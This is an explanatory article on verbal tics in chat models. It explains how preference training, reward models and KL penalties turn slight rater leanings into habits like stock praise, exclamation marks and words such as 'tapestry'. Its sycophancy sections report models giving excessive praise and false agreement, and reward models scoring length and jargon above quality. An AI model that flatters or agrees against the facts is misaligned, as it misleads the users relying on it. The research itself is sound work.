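# Emotive and stylistic quirks in language model output: causes, measurement and cost

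## What counts as a stylistic quirk, and how chat models are trained

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often write in a recognisable style. They give the same compliments in response to very different questions, use certain words far more often than people do, and end many answers with an offer of further help. These habits are stylistic quirks, or verbal tics.

Suppose a chat model gives three different answers when asked how to rename a file. The first is "Easy! Right-click the file! Choose Rename! You've got this!" The second gives the instruction in one plain sentence, but opens with "Great question" and closes with "Let me know if you'd like help with anything else". The third starts well but then repeats a word, "Right-click the the the the", until it reaches its length limit. All three are irritating, but they probably don't all have the same cause. Exclamation marks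 and stock phrases are habits of tone, which training may have rewarded. The repetition looks more like a failure in text generation or a fault in the surrounding software.

### When a repeated phrase is a tic

*Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of models from eight developers, defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern of discourse that is only weakly related to what the conversation needs at that point. An observer has to see the pattern across comparable conversations, or repeatedly within a long one, because a single gushing answer doesn't establish a tic.

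The weak tie to context matters because frequency alone would also pick out language that suits the subject or situation. An article on kidney disease has to repeat the word "glomerulus". "I'm so sorry, that sounds awful" may be the right response to a bereavement, and becomes a tic only when a model also says it about a late parcel. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that language models produced the phrase "one of the most" 2,787 times, compared with 870 times in a large body of human writing. That looks like a habit, but a count can't show which of the 2,787 uses were out of place. The paper also grants that anaphora (beginning successive clauses with the same words) can give prose weight.

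Some words with high counts aren't stylistic preferences. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave models about 500 words of a human text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the human author had written next. One version of Meta's Llama 3 used the name "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because it got stuck in a loop and repeated the name 308 times in a single document. Another version used "continuation" at 52 times the human rate because the task was to continue a text, and its outputs sometimes began with "Here is the continuation of the text". OpenAI's GPT-4o used "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate and in 23% of its outputs, which makes "tapestry" the only one of the three words that is a good candidate for a stylistic preference.

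Genre also complicates the comparison. Reinhart and colleagues point out that many of the words GPT-4o overused would go unnoticed in a novel but look strange in a news report or an academic article. So the human baseline has to be text written for the same purpose and audience as the generated text.

Even with a good baseline, somebody has to decide what the context needed, and people only partly agree about what is excessive. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, asked two American schoolteachers to mark excessive praise in model answers, giving them a definition of praise and no further training. The teachers agreed with each other at 0.58 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with the researchers' own labels averaged 0.45.

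### Kinds of tic

Wu and colleagues sort the patterns into seven categories: lexical preference, stock framing, rhetorical templates, praise and validation, canned empathy, local repetition, and excessive elaboration. They collected no new model outputs, so this is a proposed scheme for coding text rather than a measured inventory. The scheme omits exclamation marks and emoji, which can make an answer seem effusive regardless of its wording. Six groups cover most complaints if exclamation marks and emoji get their own group and praise is combined with canned empathy, since both are stock responses to the person asking. Excessive elaboration falls partly under filler, and the rest concerns length more than any recurring expression.

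| Kind of tic | Example | Where the same thing would be apt |
|---|---|---|
| Emotive punctuation and emoji | "Done! Here's your file! 🎉" | A reply to someone's good news |
| Praise and canned empathy | "What a thoughtful question"; "I hear how hard this is" | A beginner's real success; a reply that takes up the particulars of a loss |
| Favourite words | "delve", "intricate", "tapestry" | An article about weaving |
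| Fixed rhetorical templates | "It's not just a tool, it's a revolution" | A contrast that corrects something the reader believes |
| Filler openings and closings | "Certainly! Here is…"; "Let me know if…" | A long document whose opening helps the reader find a way through it |
| Local repetition | The same explanation twice in one short answer | A refrain, or a teacher's restatement |

The templates are the hardest to label because a useful contrast and an empty one can have identical grammar. Wu and colleagues found an argument about this on Weibo, the Chinese social network. One writer mocked contrasts that insert a needless negation, and another noted that ordinary human prose uses the same construction and recommended judging whole passages. A program can find sentences that match the pattern, but a reader still has to check them.

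Stylistic habits also differ between models. Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier on grammatical and rhetorical features to identify which of seven sources (six models and the human writers) had produced a text. It was right 66% of the time, against 14% for guessing, and most of its errors confused two sizes of the same model. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) reports a similar result for six models that were meant to imitate particular people's reviews. Each model's output formed its own cluster on a two-dimensional map of the texts. Such maps can exaggerate how separate the groups are, so the classifier is better evidence.

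### Tics and sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation that the facts do not support. It overlaps with verbal tics when a model expresses it in stock phrases, but unlike a tic, it does not have to recur. Tics can also occur without sycophancy, as when a model repeats a stock phrase while firmly rejecting a false claim.

Praise and agreement can also occur separately. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, a model might reply "Great question! It's actually 6", which has stock praise but no false agreement, or "Yes, 5", which has false agreement but no praise. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models also represent the two behaviours separately. They built examples from simple sums and facts, independently varying whether the user's claim was true and whether the response contained praise. For each behaviour, they took the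 model's average internal activations over examples that showed it and subtracted the average over examples that did not. The resulting vector *w* is a direction associated with the behaviour. During generation, they replaced the activations *h* at a given layer with *h* + α*w*, where a positive α pushes towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes away from it.

Pushing along the praise direction raised the rate of praise and left agreement almost unchanged, and pushing along the direction for false agreement did the reverse. This held in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and in two smaller models, though in the smaller ones each push affected the other behaviour somewhat more. The researchers had inserted the praise into the example responses themselves and did not separate deserved praise from undeserved. The experiment therefore shows that the behaviours are separable in a finished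 model, but not whether training produced them separately. It does suggest that reducing false agreement won't necessarily reduce praise.

The same group's later study of praise accounts for context, which this one left out. Praise that suits a five-year-old who has just solved a sum is excessive for an engineer who solves the same sum. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore judged praise against the user's expected ability and the quality of the contribution. They found it excessive in 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate varied widely by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning, where there is no answer key.

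They also sorted the interactions into tenths by how much praise each one warranted. For GPT-5.4, the warranted amount rose nearly 200-fold between the lowest and highest tenths, from 0.04 to 8.12, while the praise the model gave rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. The scale rests on the researchers' own judgements of excess, so the 200-fold figure deserves some caution. But praise that varies so much less than the occasion for it has the weak tie to context that defines a tic, even if the wording is different each time.

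### Answers, reasoning traces and tool calls

Many current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Models that act as agents also issue tool calls, which are structured requests to run a program or search a database. Wu and colleagues recommend annotating each kind of output separately. For instance, a thread on the Chinese developer forum V2EX tracked recurring openers in DeepSeek-R1's visible reasoning, but these are weak evidence of how its answers begin.

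Repeated tool calls are even less like a catchphrase. On 27 September 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi reported that its model MiMo-V2.6-Pro had been repeating them. Xiaomi counted a repetition when the same tool name appeared with the same arguments more than once in a response, so it did not measure prose. It had already put a corrected version into service on 25 September under the same model name, so outputs collected before and after that date come from two different models.

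### How a chat model is made

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers also charge by the token. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) estimates that 500 English words come to about 670 tokens. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text.

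A setting called temperature, *T*, affects how the sampler picks each token. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Say a model gives "Certainly" a probability of 0.6 as the opening word and "Here" 0.4. At *T* = 1, "Certainly" opens 60% of answers. At *T* = 0.5, it opens 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. At *T* = 0, where the sampler by convention always takes the most likely token, it opens every answer. A low temperature can therefore turn a mild preference into a fixed habit without any change in training. In long outputs, Milička and colleagues found that models sometimes fell into loops at *T* = 0 and tended to drift from the topic or style of the prompt at *T* = 1.

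Training starts with the base model, which learns only to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The mix of that text affects the model's style, since common phrases and formatting become likely in its output.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. Another model has often written those examples, and the model being trained can pick up the other model's pet phrases. Milička and colleagues suspect this happened with "a testament to the", which occurs 163 times per million words in their collection of generated English and never in the matched human collection. The phrase appears in instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests) from several companies and is rare or absent in base models. Training on another model's responses would explain this pattern, but the researchers offer the idea as plausible and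 did not test it.

Developers then gather preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. If the people or models labelling them slightly favour warmth, length or confident phrasing, the labels will reflect that preference. A reward model trained on the pairs learns to give any response a numerical score, and it may learn to score responses higher for opening cheerfully. Lambert stresses in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his book on this kind of training, that the score is only a proxy for what users want.

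In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates responses (rollouts), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the scores favour a style, training pushes the model towards it. Lambert gives the example of wordy, confident-sounding responses that score well without being more helpful. To limit such drift, developers usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from their earlier values. A weight called beta sets the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chat model on the preference pairs themselves, so any stylistic leaning in the labels affects the model directly.

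Most of the evidence about which stage of training gives a model its style comes from comparing base models with their "instruct" versions. Reinhart and colleagues found that the base versions of Llama 3 were close to human writing in grammar and vocabulary, and that the instruct versions were much further from it. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base model, Llama 3.1, came closest to human style overall. In *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (2026), Juzek, Ming and Hernandez had six model families continue medical abstracts, identified overused words such as "additionally" and "strategy", and linked part of the overuse to preference training. But instruct models have usually been through both SFT and preference training, so a gap between base and instruct versions is equally consistent with preference training,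 as in Juzek and colleagues' account, and with borrowed SFT examples.

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) reports the one contrary result. It compared four small base models with their instruct versions and found no statistically significant difference in style. But one pair went from about 8 times the human baseline to about 105 times and still missed significance, which suggests a very noisy measure more than an absence of change.

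Later training can also remove a habit. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports a small test in which the base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced four em dashes in 8,186 words and the instruct version produced none in 9,241.

The last influence, the system prompt, comes after training. It consists of instructions that the developer or operator places before the conversation. A line asking for a friendly tone can make the model use exclamation marks it would otherwise leave out. The system prompt can also affect how often a model refuses a request. When Milička and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to continue English texts under a minimal system prompt, at temperature 1, it refused none of them. Under a copy of the long prompt that ChatGPT reportedly used, it refused 7%.

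## Why raters and reward models favour certain marks and words

Preference training has to turn a large number of choices between two responses into a score for a single response. Most reward models do this with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a reward *r*, and that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

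P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Developers train a reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which means maximising the sum of log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)) over all the pairs. This sum doesn't include the raters' reasons for their choices.

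Suppose a crude reward model can detect only whether a response contains an exclamation mark, and gives a reward of *w* if it does and 0 if not. Pairs in which both responses have a mark, or neither does, have a reward gap of zero whatever *w* is, so they don't affect the fit. Let *p* be the share of the other pairs in which raters preferred the response with the mark. The best fit is then σ(*w*) = *p*, or *w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is positive whenever *p* is above one half. If raters preferred the response with the mark 55% of the time, *w* is 0.20. This could happen even if the raters didn't like or notice the marks, for instance if the friendlier answers also happened to be more complete.

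A real reward model learns many features at once. If it could measure completeness perfectly, exclamation marks would no longer help it predict raters' preferences, and their weight would shrink towards zero. But completeness and correctness are hard to judge from a text and punctuation is easy to detect, so punctuation tends to get some of their weight. The same applies to "Certainly", "intricate" or bold type. It also applies to DPO, which uses the same formula with an implicit reward that rises with the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model.

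### Exclamation marks, lists and emoji

Earlier research had mostly looked at length. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025; first circulated in 2024) counted how often seven patterns occurred in the preferred and rejected responses of four preference datasets. The patterns were length, bold text, lists, emoji, exclamation marks, links, and affirmative openings such as "Sure, here are…". Human users chose the preferred responses in LMSYS-Arena, and GPT-4 chose them in AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback. The fourth dataset, RLHFlow, combines several open datasets. Each cell below gives the value for preferred responses first and rejected responses second.

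| Dataset (pairs) | Who chose | Average words | Contain an exclamation mark | Contain an affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Arena (49,865) | Humans | 192 / 160 | 18.52% / 15.77% | 7.30% / 6.45% |
| AlpacaEval (169,927) | GPT-4 | 325 / 239 | 23.34% / 21.84% | 10.08% / 9.11% |
| UltraFeedback (61,135) | GPT-4 | 198 / 175 | 22.50% / 23.96% | 10.94% / 11.73% |
| RLHFlow (700,000) | Mixed | 167 / 140 | 15.41% / 15.93% | 5.58% / 5.19% |

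Zhang and colleagues conclude that humans and GPT-4 share most of these leanings and that GPT-4's are typically stronger. GPT-4's leaning is clearly stronger for bold text, which appeared in 42.76% of the responses it preferred in AlpacaEval and 16.78% of those it rejected, compared with 7.61% and 4.54% for the human raters. For exclamation marks, the gap between preferred and rejected responses is larger for humans, at 2.75 percentage points. GPT-4's gap is 1.50 points in AlpacaEval and is reversed in UltraFeedback.

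Even the human gap may mostly reflect length rather than a preference for exclamation marks. The responses people preferred were 20% longer than the ones they rejected, and a longer response has more chances to contain a mark. The share containing one was 17% higher among the preferred responses, which is about what the extra length alone could produce.

The researchers' second test removes this problem. They took responses that contained a pattern, deleted the pattern, and used seven preference models to compare the two otherwise identical versions. They tested 200 pairs for each pattern. A model with no bias for or against the pattern would pick the version containing it 50% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

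| Preference model | Exclamation marks | Affirmative opening | Emoji | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted as a judge | 80.5% | 88.75% | 86.75% | 89.5% |
| Skywork-Critic (writes a verdict) | 77.75% | 85% | 97.25% | 99.25% |
| Zephyr (implicit DPO reward) | 72% | 21% | 26.5% | 37.5% |
| Pairwise model (compares two responses) | 64.25% | 47.75% | 70.5% | 97% |
| OffsetBias (scores one response) | 38% | 30.5% | 28% | 77.5% |
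| ArmoRM (scores one response) | 34.5% | 28.5% | 55% | 98% |
| FsfairX (scores one response) | 28.5% | 59.5% | 15% | 95.5% |

Almost all of the models favoured bold text, but they split on exclamation marks. GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured them, while all three dedicated reward models that score one response at a time penalised them. Reward models therefore have no universal bias towards exclamation marks, so a chat model's tendency to use them would depend on which reward model or AI judge its developer used.

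The training data explains some of these differences. FsfairX penalised exclamation marks, and in its training set, RLHFlow, rejected responses contained them slightly more often than preferred ones. Zhang and colleagues say that Zephyr's preference for exclamation marks also matches its training set, UltraFeedback, but by their own counts the marks are more common in UltraFeedback's rejected responses. The overall shares of preferred and rejected responses that contain a mark are evidently a poor guide to what a model will learn from the pairs.

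Formatting could also outweigh substance. In one example, GPT-4 ranked a correct solution to a trigonometry problem below a more rigorous one, but reversed the ranking after the researchers put parts of the less rigorous solution in bold.

To find out how little data can create a preference for a pattern, the researchers took UltraFeedback pairs with a clear difference in quality and removed every sample containing that pattern. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred response had the pattern and the rejected one was the same text without it, and trained a reward model (built on Llama 3 8B) on the mixture. With no added pairs, the reward model chose bold text 57.5% of the time and lists 51%. Adding bold pairs equal to 0.14% of the data raised the figure for bold to 61%, 0.35% raised it to 66%, and 0.7% (about 500 pairs at most) raised it to 88%. Adding list pairs had a larger effect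 at first, raising the figure for lists to 71.5% with 0.14% and 77.5% with 0.7%.

This is good evidence that a reward model can learn to prefer a format from very few examples, but the conditions were about as favourable as possible. The added pairs all favoured the pattern, the responses in each pair differed only in that pattern, and no examples in the rest of the data favoured the opposite. Real raters are much less consistent. The researchers also ran this test only for bold and lists, so it does not show how many enthusiastic examples would make a reward model favour exclamation marks.

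### Favourite words

Words are harder to test this way, because deleting "intricate" or replacing it with a plainer word can change the sentence's meaning. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) first looked for words that become more common between a base model and its instruct version, then asked people whether they preferred texts containing those words.

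For the first step they sampled 10,000 abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, all from 2020, before chat models were in wide use. They dropped the shortest, which left 9,853. They then had Llama 3.2 3B Base and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct each continue from the first half of every abstract. After GPT-4o had stripped out loops and chatty commentary, they had over two million words from each model.

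"Nuanced" increased the most, by 8,342%, from 0.6 occurrences per million words in the base model's text to 51.4 in the instruct model's. It was followed by "nuance" used as a verb (6,301%), "firstly" (4,794%), "reliance" (3,193%) and "generalizability" (3,124%). These percentages are sensitive to chance and topic. The base model used "nuanced" only about once in all its text, so a second use would have roughly halved the increase. "Radar" rose by 2,590% merely because several of the abstracts were about radar and only the instruct model kept to the subject. But the list as a whole isn't noise, because 813 of the 814 words that the instruct model used significantly more than the base model were also significantly more common in its text than in the second halves written by humans.

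For the second step, Juzek and Ward needed pairs of texts that differed in how many of these words they contained. They defined an LHF-Score (LHF is learning from human feedback, which covers both RLHF and DPO). A word's score is its percentage increase from Base to Instruct divided by 1,000, and a text's score is the sum over all its words. Each "nuanced" therefore adds 8.3, each "underscore" adds 2.8, and each "of", which rose by only 2%, adds 0.002.

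They had the instruct model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. They threw out versions that were too long or too short, and any containing one of 21 notorious words such as "delve", since raters might have learned to dislike those. For each abstract they then paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one, and kept the 30 pairs with the widest gaps. The high versions averaged 7.2 and the low versions 1.7, a gap of 5.5. A single "nuanced" contributes more than that to the score, so in some pairs one word must have accounted for most of the gap.

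Companies often hire raters in poorer countries, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries where English is an official or widely used language. Ninety per cent were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Each was to judge 20 pairs. The researchers excluded 187 participants (46.8%), most of them for failing attention checks, and kept 4,039 of a possible 8,000 ratings. Participants chose the version with the higher LHF-Score in 52.4% of these.

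That preference may be due to chance. Juzek and Ward report a chi-square test with *p* below 0.01, but the test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each participant supplied about 19 of them and each pair of abstracts received about 135. They also fitted a mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between participants and between pairs. Its estimate of the share is 0.524, which they report as highly significant, but they compared it with zero, when chance would give 0.5. Their figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance, short of the usual threshold for significance.

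The word at the top of the list, "nuanced", also did badly. Raters chose the high-scoring version 46.6% of the time when it contained the word, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards, and suggest that "nuanced" may have become conspicuous, as "delve" did. If so, the raters who shaped Llama could have liked the word before it became a cliché, but this experiment can't show that they did.

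The first step has a weakness common to comparisons of base and instruct models, which differ in more than preference training. Juzek and Ward discount instruction tuning because nobody has shown that it causes overuse, but the words could still have come from borrowed example responses, as with "a testament to the". So the study makes it plausible that raters' taste contributed to the favourite words, but doesn't show how much. A preference of 52.4%, if real, corresponds to a Bradley-Terry reward difference of about 0.1. Whether such a small difference could matter depends on how strongly later optimisation amplifies it.

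### Where reward models and people part ways

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models favour certain features more strongly than human raters do. The researchers studied five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite a response to exaggerate it, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, to keep GPT-4o's other habits from affecting the outcome. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the scores from four reward models.

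On average, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. The models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it only 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The presence of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so people on the whole slightly disliked the features the models rewarded. Lists and sycophancy were exceptions. The reward models favoured structure about as often as people did, and they chose the more agreeable version somewhat less often. General-purpose models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the more agreeable version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

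Some of the 39.4% is noise in the human judgments, because the three judges often disagreed with each other. Their weighted agreement rate for length was 71.9%. But noise wouldn't put the reward models and the people on opposite sides of 50%, as they were for length. For vagueness, the judges were the researchers themselves.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked at 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one response in a pair was structured, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. In the controlled test, where GPT-4o added the jargon and changed little else, people chose the response with jargon only 20.9% of the time. Jargon in ordinary pairs may come with expertise, which could explain the gap. A reward model trained on those pairs can't easily distinguish jargon that comes with expertise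 from jargon that doesn't.

Recent reward models have the same weakness. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, used RM-Bench, a test that includes an Easy split, where the better answer has the more elaborate style, and a Hard split, where the worse answer does. A 70-billion-parameter reward model called INF, the best on another standard benchmark, picked the better answer 92.76% of the time on the Easy split and 52.40% on the Hard one, where guessing would give 50%. The unmodified reward model in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) scored 87.6% on the Easy split and 42.0% on the Hard one, which is below chance.

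Shinoda and colleagues also checked exclamation marks. FsfairX was right 90.78% of the time when the better answer had more of them than the worse one, and 71.13% of the time when it had fewer. For INF the figures were 97.87% and 90.72%. The answers with more marks probably differed in other ways that explain this apparent bias towards exclamation marks, since FsfairX penalised them in Zhang and colleagues' paired test. Deducting points for length raised FsfairX's 71.13% to 77.32%, which suggests that length was behind part of the gap. The paired test is better evidence for the effect of the marks themselves.

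A reward model may also learn to favour the style of particular chat models. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained small reward models repeatedly on different subsets of two human preference datasets, and compared how well they ranked a pair of responses when it was in the training data and when it wasn't. In one of the datasets, PRISM, which has responses from 21 chat models, the strongest predictor of what the reward models memorised was which chat model had written each response. The reward models had learned to recognise the chat models that people usually liked, and made many more mistakes on unseen pairs in which people had rightly preferred the response from a less popular model.

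Quirks can also earn reward this way. If a popular chat model often opens with "Certainly!", a reward model can come to score the word highly because it identifies that chat model, even if every rater was indifferent to it. Verhoeven and colleagues infer each feature's influence from a statistical model of the reward models' behaviour, so they haven't shown this for any single phrase.

### Raters' taste and users' taste

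Much of the problem seems to arise because reward models exaggerate what people want, and copying human preferences more faithfully would reduce it. But the people who label training data may want something different from the people who use the finished model. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers usually rely on a small group of labellers to represent a very large public. Juzek and Ward add that labellers tend to be young and to live in the Global South, while complaints about "delve" have come mainly from the Global North. On that view, a chat model's use of "underscore" reflects one group's taste over another's, and calling it a mistake favours the group that dislikes the word.

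There is little direct evidence for this difference in taste. Juzek and Ward recruited no comparison group of users from richer countries, so they couldn't test whether such users would have chosen differently. They also raise a simpler possibility, that anyone skimming unfamiliar abstracts for pay would treat certain words as signs of quality. The circumstances of rating do seem to matter. GPT-4 favoured bold text much less in UltraFeedback, where it rated helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following separately, than in AlpacaEval, where it gave overall verdicts, though the two datasets also contain different responses.

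Users' ratings can show the same leanings as those of hired labellers. The human votes in LMSYS-Arena and the ratings in PRISM both came from people using the chat models. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed PRISM, in which 1,396 people first said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, and then scored 29,347 responses from 1 to 100 in their own conversations. The survey hadn't mentioned length, but length had the strongest association with the scores. Among answers to the same prompt, and allowing for other features and for which model wrote them, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.56 more points. Lists and headings went with 1.93 more. On average, people who said they valued a quality did not give detectably more weight to the textual feature meant to measure it.

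These users rated longer responses as more factual and informative, and many probably were, since the median response had only 57 words. Bharadwaj and colleagues' participants chose between a response and a padded version of it, and usually rejected the padded one. Both results make sense if people like length when it adds information, while reward models learn to reward length regardless. People still chose lists when little else differed between the paired responses, so that preference looks real. Whether people prefer exclamation marks is unknown, because only models took part in that paired test.

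Users also differ in the length they prefer. By an automatic count that misses many indirect requests, 24% of the PRISM participants asked at least once for a longer answer and 7% for a shorter one. Chen and colleagues found that those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their scores. A reward model that assigns each response a single score for all users has to average over these preferences, which disadvantages the minority who want shorter answers.

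Even a perfectly representative group of raters would miss the effect of repetition across conversations. A preference pair compares two responses to one prompt, so a rater sees "What a great question" once and may reasonably find it pleasant. A regular user sees it every day, and the repetition makes it a tic. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't account for this, because the reward for a response doesn't depend on what the language model said in other conversations. Raters could therefore like the phrase in a comparison and still tire of it as regular users, even if their tastes stayed the same.

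## How optimisation turns a slight preference into a constant habit

Reinforcement learning can make a chat model use a phrase in most of its responses, even if the raters whose choices it was trained on preferred that phrase only slightly more often than not. If the phrase adds a small bonus to the score on every prompt, the model scores higher by using it every time. How often the model ends up using the phrase depends largely on the KL penalty.

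### The objective and its solution

Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the model gives response *y* to prompt *x* before reinforcement learning, and π(y|x) the probability afterwards. The earlier model is the reference model. RLHF looks for the π that maximises

E[*r*(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward of the responses the model generates. The second is beta times the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over those responses. The divergence is zero if training has changed nothing, and it grows as training moves probability to responses that used to be rare.

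*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation of the solution. For any one prompt the probabilities must sum to 1, so making one response more likely makes others less likely. At the best π, no such shift can improve the total. That requires *r*(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) to have the same value for every response, and rearranging gives

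π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(*r*(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers working on language models largely rediscovered it independently.

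Z(x) cancels when one response is compared with another. Suppose that opening with "Certainly!" adds *d* to the reward of any response, and that the opening is unrelated to everything else that affects the reward. Then

new odds of the opening = old odds × exp(*d* / β)

The multiplier depends on the ratio of *d* to beta, so even a tiny bonus can have a large effect if beta is smaller still.

### From 52.4% to most responses

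Juzek and Ward's raters chose the texts with more of the favourite words 52.4% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.096. Suppose a single feature adds that much reward and starts in 1% of responses, or odds of 1 to 99. With a beta of 0.05, its odds rise by a factor of exp(1.92), or 6.8, and it then appears in about 6.5% of responses. With a beta of 0.02, the factor is 122 and the share is about 55%.

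| Beta | Odds multiplied by | Final share, starting from 1% | Final share, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6% | 72% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 6.5% | 87% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 55% | 99% |

If beta is 1 and the model starts out using the feature half the time, it would end up using it exactly as often as raters chose it. A smaller beta exaggerates their preference. If the bonus is the same for every prompt, so is the multiplier, which is how a slight preference could produce a habit with little connection to context.

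These numbers are only illustrative. The 52.4% may be due to chance, and the texts behind it differed in several words. If five words contributed equally, each would account for about 0.019, and a beta of 0.02 would raise one of them from 1% to 2.6% rather than to 55%. The effect of beta also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested betas from 0.001 to 0.3, though with a different kind of reward.

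Real training also stops short of the optimum because it runs for a limited number of steps. How fast a feature spreads depends on how common it already is. In the simplest case, where one adjustable number controls whether a response has the feature, the average push from the reward is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)*d*, where *p* is the share of responses that have the feature and *d* is the difference in average reward between responses with and without it. The push is about 25 times weaker when *p* is 1% than when it is 50%. A rare phrase would therefore spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it neared 100% of responses, and a developer who stopped training early might never notice it.

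### One score for every word

A phrase can also become more common even if it does not itself raise the reward. The reward model scores only the finished response, so the training algorithm has to determine which of perhaps several hundred tokens contributed to the score. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes this as the credit-assignment problem.

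The usual algorithms only roughly identify which tokens earned a response its score. They first calculate an advantage, which is how far the response scored above or below expectation. The expectation is often the average score of several rollouts for the same prompt. The algorithms then make the response's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) points out that because a single score feeds into every token's advantage, the advantages within a response often have the same sign, so the update barely distinguishes between tokens.

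*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives the example of a model that wrote a database query in which only the selected column was wrong. The training method combined several rewards, and the credit for the correct parts outweighed the penalty for the error, so training reinforced the whole query, including the wrong column.

The same thing could happen with "Certainly!". Suppose a model answers a question eight times, giving four clear answers and four muddled ones. Each clear answer gets an advantage of +1 and each muddled one gets −1. If three of the clear answers and one of the muddled ones open with "Certainly!", their advantages add up to +2, so training makes the opening more likely even though it did nothing to make the answers clear.

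Over thousands of prompts, coincidences of this kind should mostly cancel out, unless the phrase really does tend to accompany better answers, perhaps because the model learned both from the same example responses. A phrase can also get stuck. If all eight answers open with "Certainly!", the four positive and four negative pushes on it add up to zero, so the reward no longer does anything to remove it, and only the KL penalty still pushes the phrase back towards its old frequency.

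The direct evidence comes from queries and reasoning problems, so applying it to verbal tics is an inference from how the algorithms work. Some newer methods are designed to divide credit more finely. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), for instance, gives more credit to the tokens that most influenced the final answer.

### A bias towards familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose another way training could favour stock responses. They argue that raters prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better, and call this typicality bias. It would fit older findings in psychology, for example that people come to like things they have seen often and tend to believe text that is easy to read.

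They measure how typical a response is by its log-probability under the base model. Leaving out a noise term that cancels, they write the reward as

*r*(x, y) = *r*_true(x, y) + α log π₀(y|x)

where *r*_true is the response's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the solution above gives

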